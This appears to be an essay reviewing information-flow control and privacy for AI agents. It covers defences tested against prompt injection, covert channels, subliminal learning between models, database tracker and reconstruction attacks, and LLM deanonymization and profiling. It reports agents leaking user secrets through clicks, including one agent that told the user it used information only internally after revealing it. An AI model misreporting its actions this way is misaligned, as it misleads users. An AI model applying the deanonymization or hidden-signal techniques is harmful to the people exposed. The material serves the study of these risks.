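SPA writes a complete plan before any tool runs and checks every flow in it, including flows through the plan's choices. It keeps the labels on results it saves for later requests. With the checks on, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but task completion fell by nearly half. Girrens and Wang attribute the drop mainly to the integrity rules, which reject plans that use outside data in sensitive actions, even though many legitimate tasks require this.

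APPA tries to recover when its checks block a call. Before the call runs, it works out the label the conversation would have afterward. If a single tool would both read a confidential ledger and email it out, APPA can therefore stop the tool before it reads anything. If the call fails the check, APPA searches a fixed set of remedies. The agent may be able to complete a missing earlier step, get approval for this one call from an authority such as a manager, or pass the data through a trusted filter. It can also read risky material in a separate branch, which starts with the main conversation's label and can return its findings in a fixed form, such as a ticket number.

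Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a suite of 20 office workflows. It completed nearly as many as agents with permissive policies, and no attack succeeded. When they removed the search for remedies, completion with the model GPT-5.6 Luna fell to 35%. On AgentThreatBench, a benchmark from another group, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks, again with no successful attack. They left out AgentDojo because current models resist its attacks without any defence, so it no longer distinguishes strong defences from weak ones. APPA's remedies allow exceptions, and Kravchenko and colleagues describe the guarantee as authorised and audited release, not general noninterference.

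### Who decides the label

All these tests started with labels already in place. The FIDES experiments on AgentDojo labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which nobody could do for a real inbox. For confidentiality, they treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. This default is sensible, but it would stop Ana's assistant from giving the time of her appointment to the friend driving her there.

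Labels could also come from the tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) describes labelling by hand as costly and proposes that tool servers declare whether their data is sensitive. If a server answers "unsure", the system asks the user. This could work within a company, which can choose its suppliers, but on an open market someone would have to decide which declarations to believe. FIDES and related systems assume that the tools are trustworthy, as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge. APPA accepts unlabelled data as "unknown" and blocks a call that depends on it if nothing can supply the label.

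Even an honest tool cannot declare a label that is right for every use, because whether information should be shared depends on the context. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as flows of information that fit the norms of their setting. It describes each flow by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and "transmission principle" (the condition under which sharing is appropriate). *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) gives the example of a buyer's home address on an online marketplace. The retailer's delivery team should get the address after checkout, but a colleague in marketing should not, nor should a courier firm's employee who asks for it during a chat about laptops.

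A label that lists permitted readers can distinguish the delivery team from the marketing team, but not a courier making a delivery from the same courier making conversation. For that, the label would have to include the purpose, and the agent would have to establish the purpose of each request, which the person asking may misstate. The label on the day of Ana's appointment also depends on purpose. The day is low for the hospital's receptionist and high for Ana's manager, but for her company's personnel department it may be low if she applies for medical leave and high if the department is planning redundancies.

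Older systems could avoid much of this because their programs did fixed jobs. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that no developer can do this for an agent, because users describe each task in ordinary language and may change it along the way. Reliably translating those descriptions into formal rules is another open problem, and enforcing a rule does not show that the user wanted it.

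When a label depends on the data, the label itself can be secret. For example, if Ana's assistant answers questions about ordinary meetings but refuses questions about medical ones, her employer can infer from a refusal that the meeting is medical.

### How well models judge what to share

Language models could decide case by case what is appropriate to share, but testing them requires a set of right answers. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes benchmarks that draw these from HIPAA, the American health privacy law, or from court rulings, but few everyday exchanges have come before a court. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines privacy laws with simulated opinions. It has a model judge each flow as a strict, a moderate and a relaxed person would, and protects an item only if all three object to sharing it. This gives firm answers but leaves out cases on which people disagree.

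Guo and colleagues tested 12 agents on 936 tasks that involved email, calendars and other applications. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, but the share in which agents disclosed protected data ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to encourage oversharing and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked. The differences between kinds of data are more informative. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of protected credit card details, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Calendars were the leakiest source. Agents seem better at recognising data that is sensitive almost everywhere than data that is sensitive only in context, such as the day of Ana's appointment, which looks more like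 a booking detail than a medical record.

*Capable but Careless* (2026), which tested agents that operate ordinary applications, attributes such leaks to agents including more information than the task calls for. In most cases, the agent does not deliberately reveal a secret. Agents are also inconsistent across runs, so when Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in a different agent framework, OpenClaw.

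Ebead and colleagues simulated conversations in which one character holds private information and another asks for it. With an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the holder always shared with a rightful recipient who needed the information, and never with someone who had neither a need nor a relevant role. It was more likely to share wrongly when a real process required the information but the wrong person asked for it. This suggests the model gave too much weight to whether someone needed the information and too little to who was asking.

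Testing an assistant on a single message can also make it look more discreet than it is. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, draft replies for users with something to hide, and then sent two ordinary follow-up questions. After the follow-ups, the rate at which another model guessed the exact secret rose by 11.8 points if the reply had been vague, 8.3 points if it had avoided the subject, and 3.9 points if it had replaced the truth with a plausible invention. In Ana's case, using an invention would mean that the assistant lies to her employer.

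Training can improve these judgements. The CIMemories benchmark gives a model facts about a fictional user, and each fact is marked as appropriate or inappropriate to share for each task. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that over 48 tasks, a small model improperly disclosed about 26% of the private facts at least once, and that training cut this to under 5%. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that seemingly harmless training for helpfulness can have the opposite effect, such as making a model bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites evidence that models' judgements differ more from people's as situations become more detailed, and that these judgements change with how someone describes the situation.

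If a model assigns the labels, a proof about tracking them guarantees only that the agent will respect the model's choices. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) argues against looking for one privacy method that works everywhere and recommends building systems for particular uses. An assistant that only books hospital appointments could have most of its labels fixed in advance, but Ana's could not, because it handles whatever she asks. It could ask her whenever it is unsure, as a form-filling assistant in *PrivacyFlow* does. But the FIDES team warns that people tire of such requests, and if Ana approves them without reading them, she is no longer deciding the labels.

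## Actions and the environment as channels

Even if Ana chose every label correctly, her employer could learn her secret without receiving any labelled data. The employer might infer it from what the assistant does after reading her calendar, or from what it has changed in places where other people look.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service, meaning a program that someone else owns. The confinement problem is how to make sure that the service cannot pass the data to the service's owner.

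The service can leak the data even if it cannot save it or send messages. The service's owner must receive a copy of the bill, and even a bill in a restricted format can encode a few bits or tens of bits. The service can also signal through files that it may only read. Some systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. On such a system, the owner's program cannot open a file for writing while the service has it open, but can once the service closes it. Each attempt gives the owner one bit, and two more files, used the same way, keep the two programs synchronized. The service can even signal by varying its load on the machine, which changes how fast other programs run.

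Lampson called this last kind of channel covert, meaning that nobody intended it to carry information. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Total isolation would work but is impractical, since a program that reads a disk or shares a processor already affects others. He proposed masking, a rule that the customer must determine everything the service puts into its bill and its covert channels. The customer can work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system can hold the service to a set pace by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads. If the customer sets the bill and the pace without using the secret, both stay the same whatever the secret is, as noninterference requires.

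Lampson worried about a service that might leak information on purpose, but an AI assistant can leak it just by doing its job well, because the right action often depends on what the assistant has read.

### Tasks that require interference

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which introduced FIDES, calls a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it for every possible state of the data, and data-dependent otherwise. Forwarding the latest three emails to a colleague is data-independent because the same two calls work whatever the emails contain. Completing everything due today in a to-do app is data-dependent because the right calls depend on what is on the list.

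*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* uses this distinction to compare agent designs, but it also leads to a short proof that some tasks are incompatible with noninterference. Let *D* be the set of possible starting states, and for each state *d* let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences, including the final response, that solve the task. The task is data-dependent if no sequence belongs to every *S*(*d*):

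⋂ *S*(*d*) = ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*.

Assume that the starting states differ only in high data, that the observer sees every action, and that the agent is deterministic. Since the low data is always the same and every action is a low output, noninterference requires the agent to perform the same sequence from every state. If that sequence always solved the task, it would belong to every *S*(*d*), but no sequence does, so the agent fails from at least one state. Apart from determinism, the proof assumes nothing about how the agent works, so a more capable model would face the same limit.

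Ana's assistant faces the same limit when it acts as it did when her employer asked it to name a free day. Suppose the employer tells it to book a meeting on a weekday when she is free, in a calendar that the whole office can see. If only the day of her hospital appointment varies, an assistant that satisfies noninterference must either book nothing or sometimes book over the appointment. An assistant that always books a free day reveals something with every booking, since a meeting on Wednesday means that the appointment is on another day. Explicit secrecy, the weaker property that FIDES guarantees, avoids this conflict by ignoring what the choice of action reveals.

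Again, choosing at random does not help. A random agent's probabilities cannot depend on the secret, and every sequence fails from at least one of the *n* starting states, so the agent's failure probabilities across those states add up to at least 1. It therefore fails with probability at least 1/*n* from at least one state. An assistant that books one of the five days at random will clash with the hospital one time in five.

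The proof does not apply if the office calendar already shows that Ana is out on Wednesday, because that fact is then low and the assistant can avoid Wednesday without interference. The assistant could also use actions that the office cannot see. It could always book the meeting for Wednesday and ask the hospital to move Ana's appointment whenever it falls on that day. The office would see the same booking every time and the meeting would never clash, but Ana's medical care would have to fit around her employer's meetings. The proof therefore applies to the visible actions only when no single sequence of them can be made to work for every secret by adding hidden actions.

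Changing the task can also help. If the employer would accept a call at 7 p.m., after the clinic closes, the same booking works whenever the appointment is.

### Leaks that the task does not require

Agents also reveal secrets when the task gives them no reason to. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, as web-browsing agents. In one scenario, the agent looks up the user's role in a trade union and then registers the user for a community event on another website. The user has told the agent not to share personal details with any website. The event site offers registration through several organisations, including the union, and a general option that names none of them. Every option completes the registration. The site does not ask about the union, but its log records which option the agent chose.

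Shahriar and colleagues define a behavioural side channel as a visible choice whose probabilities depend on the secret, which is a failure of noninterference. Across 20 kinds of secret, agents chose the option matching a secret in 61.1% of sessions when they had read that secret and in 1.2% when they had read a different one. They chose a general option in 87.2% of sessions when they had not visited the first site and in 31.2% when they had. Unlike in Ana's booking, an agent here could have satisfied noninterference and still completed the task.

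Models seem to recognise disclosure more readily in words than in actions. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent noted before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned, but it still revealed the secret in 56.7% of those sessions. In one case, Claude opened the help page for the user's own subscription tier and then told the user that it had used the information only internally. Agents very rarely revealed the user's bank or health provider, but often revealed an occupation or a subscription tier. The websites were simple and artificial, so the rates may differ on real sites.

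Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *SPILLage*, studied AI agents shopping on the real Amazon and eBay sites. Each of the 180 tasks came with a message that mixed details the agent needed with details it did not. For example, a user who wants glucose test strips might also mention a recent divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or clicking a product filter that refers to it. Roh and colleagues ran each task with three older OpenAI models in two agent frameworks, for 1,080 runs, and used another language model to help find the disclosures.

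They report that agents overshare five times as much through actions such as clicks as through typed text. That figure counts explicit disclosures by GPT-4o on Amazon in the Browser Use framework, with 905 through actions and 182 through text. The same model and framework showed the opposite pattern on eBay, with 28 through actions and 58 through text. On Amazon, disclosures that a site would have to infer also came mostly through text, by 325 to 45, and counting both kinds lowers the ratio of actions to text to just under two to one. The ratio depends on the setting, but a filter that checked only typed text would have missed hundreds of disclosures on Amazon.

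In a small test with 13 users, telling the agent not to use irrelevant information raised the oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant details before the agent saw them worked better, because an agent can't act on a fact it never received. Removal also raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. Ana's assistant can't use this remedy when it books the meeting, because the task depends on her calendar.

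These counts do not show how much an observer could learn about a person. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, gave four models the records of agents' tool calls on behalf of 1,000 invented users, but not the conversations. The models guessed users' attributes correctly 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% without the records. Linking a user's records across travel, health, shopping and career tasks raised the figure to 32.77%. The models recovered specific identifiers in only 35 of 16,000 guesses. The arguments and results of the calls revealed much more than the names and order of the tools. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) considers an observer who sees only which sites an agent visits, in what order, and the timing and size of the traffic. Shahriar and colleagues cite it as evidence that such traffic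 can reveal a user's traits.

### Outside readers

People can also learn from an agent's actions without watching the agent, because they change things that others later read. Suppose Ana's assistant moves her hospital appointment and takes the last place on Thursday. A colleague who wants to see the same doctor will find that Thursday is full. An assistant that buys a scarce train ticket may raise the price for the next passenger, and one that moves a meeting changes a calendar that every guest can read. Even a web search may add to a site's visitor statistics.

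These effects limit what a proof about the agent can guarantee, because the guarantee ends once an output reaches an outside reader that does not follow the same rules as the agent. Suppose the assistant writes a value *e* that depends on a secret *h*, and the proof treats *e* as a high output because only the hospital should receive it. The hospital's website then publishes *r*(*e*), such as a list of free places. If *r*(*e*) changes when *e* changes, the public list can depend on *h*, even though the proof about the assistant is correct.

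Lampson's rule is that a confined program may call another program only if that program is trusted or is itself confined. An operating system can enforce this inside one computer, but an open-world agent deals with booking sites, shops and people, and nobody can confine all of them. Agents can also affect one another through what they share. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents communicated with each other.

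Agents overlook some outside readers who are easy to foresee. *PrivacyFlow* includes a benchmark of 986 sequences of office and household tasks, and specifies who may know each sensitive fact. It identifies calendar descriptions and group threads as common places for leaks because they reach more people than the task requires. In a pilot study, an agent revealed relatives' health needs and a couple's separation when it sent an itinerary for a family reunion.

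Across the six models in the main test, agents avoided improper disclosures of all kinds in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. Sequences averaged about six tasks. If tasks were independent, agents with those per-task rates would complete about 10% to 51% of six-task sequences without an improper disclosure, so most of the drop may come from repeated exposure.

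### Subliminal learning

An outside reader may also pick up something that a person inspecting the data could not find. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it about its favourite animal. The student had never seen the instruction about cats, but it sometimes named cats more often than it had before training.

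Here the teacher's preference is the high input and the list of numbers is the low output. Any number would be an acceptable continuation, just as any option on the event site would complete the registration, but the teacher's choice depends on its preference. Filtering out words does not remove this dependence. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the signal comes from how often the teacher uses each number. They replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher had begun its answers with each number. In small models called Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, compared with only 5% to 36% in another family, OLMo.

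The strength of the effect depends greatly on the student. According to Tang and colleagues, Cloud's group attributed it to shared starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Under certain conditions, training a student on any output of a teacher that began with the same weights moves the student towards the teacher. Nief and colleagues found that the effect weakened or disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. It also disappeared when training adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on and needs less computation. They concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

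Tang and colleagues found transfer when they adjusted all the weights, and also between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, but it was usually much weaker. Among Pythia students that showed a stronger preference than every comparison model, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student began as the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model.

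None of this affects whether the teacher satisfies noninterference, because the definition concerns the numbers and not who can decode them. Label tracking could catch the leak when the preference comes from an instruction, since the numbers would take on the instruction's label. But Tang and colleagues trained the preference into their teachers' weights, and FIDES treats the model itself as trusted and public. If a company trained a model on Ana's medical correspondence, a system like FIDES would have no label for what the model had learned from it. However, these experiments transferred general preferences, not particular facts such as the date of an appointment.

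### Influences too small to matter

Noninterference requires the low outputs to be equal, so even a tiny physical effect can violate it. Suppose Ana's assistant takes a millisecond longer to reply if her appointment is on Monday. If the observer can measure reply times, this delay violates noninterference just as a message naming the day would.

Lampson pointed out that noise does not close such a channel. Suppose other causes make reply times vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. One reply reveals almost nothing about the extra millisecond, but the average of 1,600 independent replies has a standard deviation of only 0.25 milliseconds. An observer who knows the usual average and guesses "Monday" whenever the measured average is more than half a millisecond above it will be right about 98% of the time.

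The objection is still partly right. Ana's employer could not ask 1,600 questions in a week without attracting attention, and after that week the secret would matter little. A website that her assistant uses every day for years would have a much better chance of learning a lasting fact, such as a chronic illness. Whether a small influence is harmless depends on how often someone can observe it and how long the secret matters, and the exact definition includes neither.

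*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states a version of noninterference with a tolerance, in which the probabilities of what leaves an agent may differ by at most δ between any two secrets. Exact noninterference is the case δ = 0. Suppose Ana's assistant books the meeting at random on one of her four free days, so it never falls on the day of her appointment. The probability of a Tuesday booking is 1/4 if the appointment is on Monday and 0 if it is on Tuesday, so δ is 1/4.

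No assistant that always books a free weekday can do better. If the appointment is on Monday, the assistant must choose among the other four days, so at least one of them has a probability of 1/4 or more of being booked. That day has a probability of 0 when the appointment falls on it.

The definition does not determine whether 1/4 is small enough for Ana. Li and colleagues use the property as a standard for comparison and do not claim that PACE, their defence for tool-using agents, satisfies it. Lampson expected that fully enforcing masking could take a lot of resources. For customers willing to accept some leakage, he suggested limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

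## Inferring secrets from permitted information

In the examples so far, Ana's employer learned about her appointment from an assistant that had read her calendar. People can also work out a secret by combining facts they are allowed to know, without access to any source that contains it. Noninterference does not prevent this, because it limits how far outputs may depend on secret inputs, and a conclusion drawn entirely from low data has no secret input. Tracking labels does not help either, because the join of two low labels is low.

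### Trackers

Designers of statistical databases faced this problem in the 1970s. These databases answer questions about groups, such as the total salary of a department, but keep individual records secret. Even one total violates noninterference, since changing any salary in the group changes the total, so someone has to classify totals as low. Denning and Schlorer's *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* warns that each innocuous statistic contains traces of the data behind it, and that correlating enough of them can reveal facts about one person.

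An obvious precaution is to refuse questions about very small groups. The database must also refuse questions about nearly everyone, because a questioner could subtract that answer from the overall total. *The Tracker*, a 1979 paper by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed how to get around both rules. In its example, a college with 12 employees has a database that answers questions only about groups of 2 to 10 people. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the database will not give the total salary of female computer science professors. But it will give the total for all five women, which is $90,000, and the total for the four women who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

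The group of four women is a tracker for Dodd, meaning a permitted group that forms another permitted group when Dodd is added. The men in this college are a general tracker, which works for anyone in the database. The questioner asks for the total salary of everyone who is a man or is Dodd ($119,000) and of everyone who is a woman or is Dodd ($90,000). These add up to $209,000, which counts Dodd twice and everyone else once. The database will not give the total for all 12 employees, but adding the men's total to the women's gives $194,000. Subtracting that from $209,000 again gives Dodd's salary, $15,000.

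If the smallest permitted group has *k* people, any group that includes at least 2*k* people and excludes at least 2*k* is a general tracker. Designers can be sure of ruling out general trackers only if *k* is more than a quarter of the people in the database, which leaves few permitted questions. Denning and colleagues warned that the records may not be secure even then.

*Secure Databases* (1979), which appeared in the same journal issue, explains why information-flow control was unsuitable for this problem. Such controls track where data came from, but not what it means or what has already been released. A system that tracks labels would label $90,000 and $75,000 as low, and therefore their difference as low, even if that difference reveals a secret.

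### Reconstruction from inexact answers

Another precaution is to make every answer slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that small errors are not enough if the questioner can ask enough questions.

Suppose a database records whether each of *n* patients has a condition, and reports how many patients in any chosen group have it, with an error of at most *E*. The questioner asks about every possible group, then searches for any list of *n* yes-or-no values that agrees with all the answers to within *E*. At least one such list exists, because the true list agrees with them.

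Any list that the search finds must be close to the truth. Some patients may have the condition but be marked as healthy on the list. The true count for this group is its size, and the count according to the list is zero. The database's answer was within *E* of both, so the group has at most 2*E* members. The same reasoning applies to healthy patients marked as ill, so the list contains at most 4*E* mistakes. With 1,000 patients and answers off by up to 10, the questioner gets at least 960 patients right.

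Nobody could ask about every group, since 1,000 patients form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that roughly *n*(log *n*)² randomly chosen questions are enough to reconstruct almost the whole database in practical computing time if the errors are much smaller than √*n*. For a million patients, √*n* is 1,000, so errors well below 0.1% of the database offer little protection. This result prompted work on differential privacy, which limits what all the answers together can reveal about any one person.

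### Inference and aggregation

*NCSC Technical Report*, a guide by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, separates inference from aggregation. Inference means deducing high information from low information, as in Dodd's case. Aggregation means that a collection is more sensitive than any item in it, so anyone who has the collection has the secret without deducing anything. For example, a company's employee names and the salaries it pays may each be public, while the pairing of names with salaries is secret.

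Designers can often protect a pairing by labelling the link between the two lists. Ashby and colleagues considered large collections of one kind of item much harder to protect, and described that as a research problem. Aggregation also makes inference easier. A colleague who sees Ana leave early one Thursday learns very little, but a year's record of her early departures might reveal the schedule of a medical treatment.

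Many database researchers had simplified the problem with a closed-world assumption, under which a questioner uses only what the database contains. Ashby and colleagues objected that real adversaries also use common sense, general knowledge and expertise in the subject. Language models have given adversaries easy access to all three.

### What language models infer from posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first thorough study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. The researchers took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, and spent about 112 hours labelling whatever they could work out about eight attributes, including age, location and income. They then gave the comments to nine models. GPT-4 did best, matching the labels 85.5% of the time with its first guess and 95.2% with three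 guesses. It matched 86.2% of the location labels, 78.3% of the age labels and 62.5% of the income labels, although only 40 profiles had a usable income label.

In one example, GPT-4 read a comment about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn" and inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. Even after commercial anonymising software had removed every place name it recognised, GPT-4 still inferred writers' locations correctly about 55% of the time.

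Because the labels came from people reading much the same material, GPT-4's accuracy figures show how closely it agreed with careful readers, not how often it was right about the writers' lives. The larger change was in speed and cost. Staab and colleagues estimated that the model took 1/240 of the time human readers did and cost 1/100 as much.

A more recent profiler, *GraphProfiler* (2026), cites the posts that support each of its conclusions. It inferred attributes correctly 86.7% of the time on SynthPAI, a benchmark of invented profiles, and 84.6% on another benchmark, PANDORA. Deleting the posts it cited reduced its accuracy much more than deleting the same number of random posts. A writer who knew which few posts mattered could therefore delete only those, though a different profiler might find other clues in the remaining posts.

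### Linking accounts to people

An inferred age or city does more harm when attached to a name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find the name. They started with 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

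In a larger test, the researchers matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system first shortlisted accounts with similar content, then had stronger models compare the candidates and decide whether to name one. At a setting where 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45.1% of the matching accounts. A method adapted from pre-LLM research found 0.1%. These users had all disclosed their identities at some point, so people who try to stay anonymous are probably harder to find.

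Lermen and colleagues also measured how the risk grows as people write more. They took Reddit users who discussed films in several communities, split each user's posts in two, and tried to match the halves. With 90% of matches correct, they found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single film title doesn't identify anyone, so the increase comes from combining several titles.

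Language models do not always beat older methods of identifying people from anonymous data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings that the company released without names. Researchers later traced the ratings to individuals. Given two of a user's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, GPT-5 picked the right user out of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. A separate test is more worrying for agents in ordinary use, because Claude 4.5 identified the person in 16 of 20 cases even though the task did not ask for anyone's identity.

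Text can still identify a person after identifiers are removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on public facts about real people, so that they could check every answer. The five best of the 15 model configurations they tested named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. Some models named 15% to 28% without searching the web, from what they had learned in training. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had identified. At least one model still identified 85.3% of them. All the subjects had publicly answered questions about themselves on Reddit, so they had left more public information about themselves than most people do.

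Removing names from prompts also protects people unevenly. Some services pass users' questions to AI companies without revealing who sent them. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether a company with a user's earlier conversations could recognise new ones as theirs. It could recognise at least one new conversation from about 50% to 75% of users in a collection of programming conversations, but from at most about 10% in a general collection. Both figures are with the system allowed to wrongly match 10% of people whose earlier conversations it does not have.

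*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds profiles of people from public sources, starting with little more than a name and an employer or university. It assembled profiles in under 10 minutes for less than $3, and more than 90% of the facts in them were accurate. The paper distinguishes facts implied by one source from "mosaic" facts, which appear in no single source but can be inferred by combining several. In its example, a student posts a conference acceptance email with the personal details hidden and says it is for a first paper. Another post mentions good food near the campus and shows the student's city. Combining the two posts with the conference's public list of papers gives the student's name.

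### Ana's week in four questions

Suppose Ana's assistant may tell her employer whether she is free on a given day but may not say when she is at the hospital. The employer knows that she has one hospital appointment that week and is otherwise free, and asks about Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. The first "no" reveals the day of the appointment, and if all four answers are "yes", it is on Friday. If every day is equally likely, the employer needs 2.8 questions on average. An employer who can ask about several days at once never needs more than three.

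Each of these answers breaks noninterference, so the assistant needs an exception to give them. The exception in FIDES for answers that carry little information, such as yes or no, would allow all of them. As with the controls that *Secure Databases* criticised, a rule that checks each answer separately keeps no record of the others.

The inference is easy because Ana's week is otherwise empty. If she had other engagements, any of them might explain a "no". But assistants can also give away secrets in replies to people who aren't looking for them. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the stored memories of invented users and had them answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. Some of the memories pointed to a sensitive fact, such as diabetes or financial trouble, that the reply did not need. Another model then read only the reply and guessed the user's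 private attributes.

When told not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but a guesser reading their replies worked it out in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3%, respectively. For example, a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies suggests diabetes. Huang and colleagues gave the guesser three tries at each reply and counted a case as a leak if any of five replies gave the fact away, so a single message is less risky than these figures suggest. They also ran each case without the sensitive memories and subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the fact anyway. This comparison resembles a test of noninterference, and it detects the leak because the secret was among the assistant's inputs.

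### Refusing to answer

One remedy is for the assistant to refuse questions that would reveal too much. Refusing only for the day of the appointment would reveal that day, as with medical meetings, but the assistant could stop answering after a fixed number of questions. One honest answer would still give the employer a one-in-five chance of learning the day, two answers a two-in-five chance, and three answers a three-in-five chance. If the limit applies to each person separately, two colleagues can get around it by asking two questions each and sharing the answers.

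Military database designers considered giving false answers instead. *Inference and Cover Stories* notes that a cover story may need some true details to be believable, because one wrong detail can lead a reader to doubt the rest of the record and look for the truth another way. Ana's assistant could claim that she is also busy on Tuesday, which would leave her employer with two possible days, but she would lose one of her free days.

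Companies that run the models also struggle to make them refuse. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that models refused between 0% and 10.7% of requests to profile someone, depending on the company. Lermen and colleagues doubt that better refusals would stop their method, because each step looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking. When Wen and Li instructed models to protect privacy, the rate of correct identification in their sample of interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching, so someone who read the search results would have it too.

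### Labelling what can be inferred

Another approach is to give a high label to any fact that would reveal a secret. A database designer can do this for a known pairing, such as names and salaries. In Ana's case, "free on Monday" would become high because it helps to locate the appointment. The same fact about every other day would also become high, so the assistant could say nothing about her week. For online posts, the designer would have to predict every conclusion that anyone might draw from them, including conclusions that depend on posts not yet written.

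Labelling the conclusion instead of the evidence is more practical. An assistant could treat anything it infers about Ana's health as high, even if it used only public sources. This would stop it from passing the conclusion on, but the assistant would need some way to recognise a health fact by its content, since the label no longer comes from the source. It also would not stop the employer from giving the same posts to another model.

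Huang and colleagues suggest filtering out memories that a task does not need. Neither this nor removing irrelevant details from shopping requests can help with scheduling, because scheduling depends on the secret.

### Restricting use

Even if neither the evidence nor the conclusion can stay secret, a rule might still govern how people use the information. Chen and colleagues locate the harm in a stranger combining information for one purpose when people published it for another, limited purpose. In terms of contextual integrity, this flow breaks the condition under which they shared it. Restricting use also leaves room for inferences that people want. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that inference is both central to personalising an assistant and a risk to privacy. Ana might be glad if her assistant worked out that she needs a quiet afternoon after the hospital, but upset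 if her employer did.

A rule about how information may be used is hard to enforce against people, since the employer can act on a guess without telling anyone. It is easier to apply to an AI agent, because the operator can record the agent's searches and check whether it was assembling a profile. Wen and Li recommend checking what agents retrieve and combine, as well as their final outputs. But this depends on the operator wanting to enforce the rule, and the operator may be Ana's employer, who might not want to.

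Use restrictions would not have protected Dodd, because the questioner learned her salary from answers the database gave for legitimate research. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork argues that publishing accurate statistics without exposing individuals would remain difficult even with perfect control over who can access information, where it flows and what people use it for.

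### Profiles from public data

An agent that reads only public posts satisfies noninterference trivially. It has no high inputs, so two input sequences with the same low part are identical, and the agent's outputs, or their probabilities, must match. This holds even if the agent infers Ana's secret illness from her posts and describes it accurately. Noninterference compares runs in which the secret changes and the low data stays the same, but Ana's posts would have been different if she had been well.

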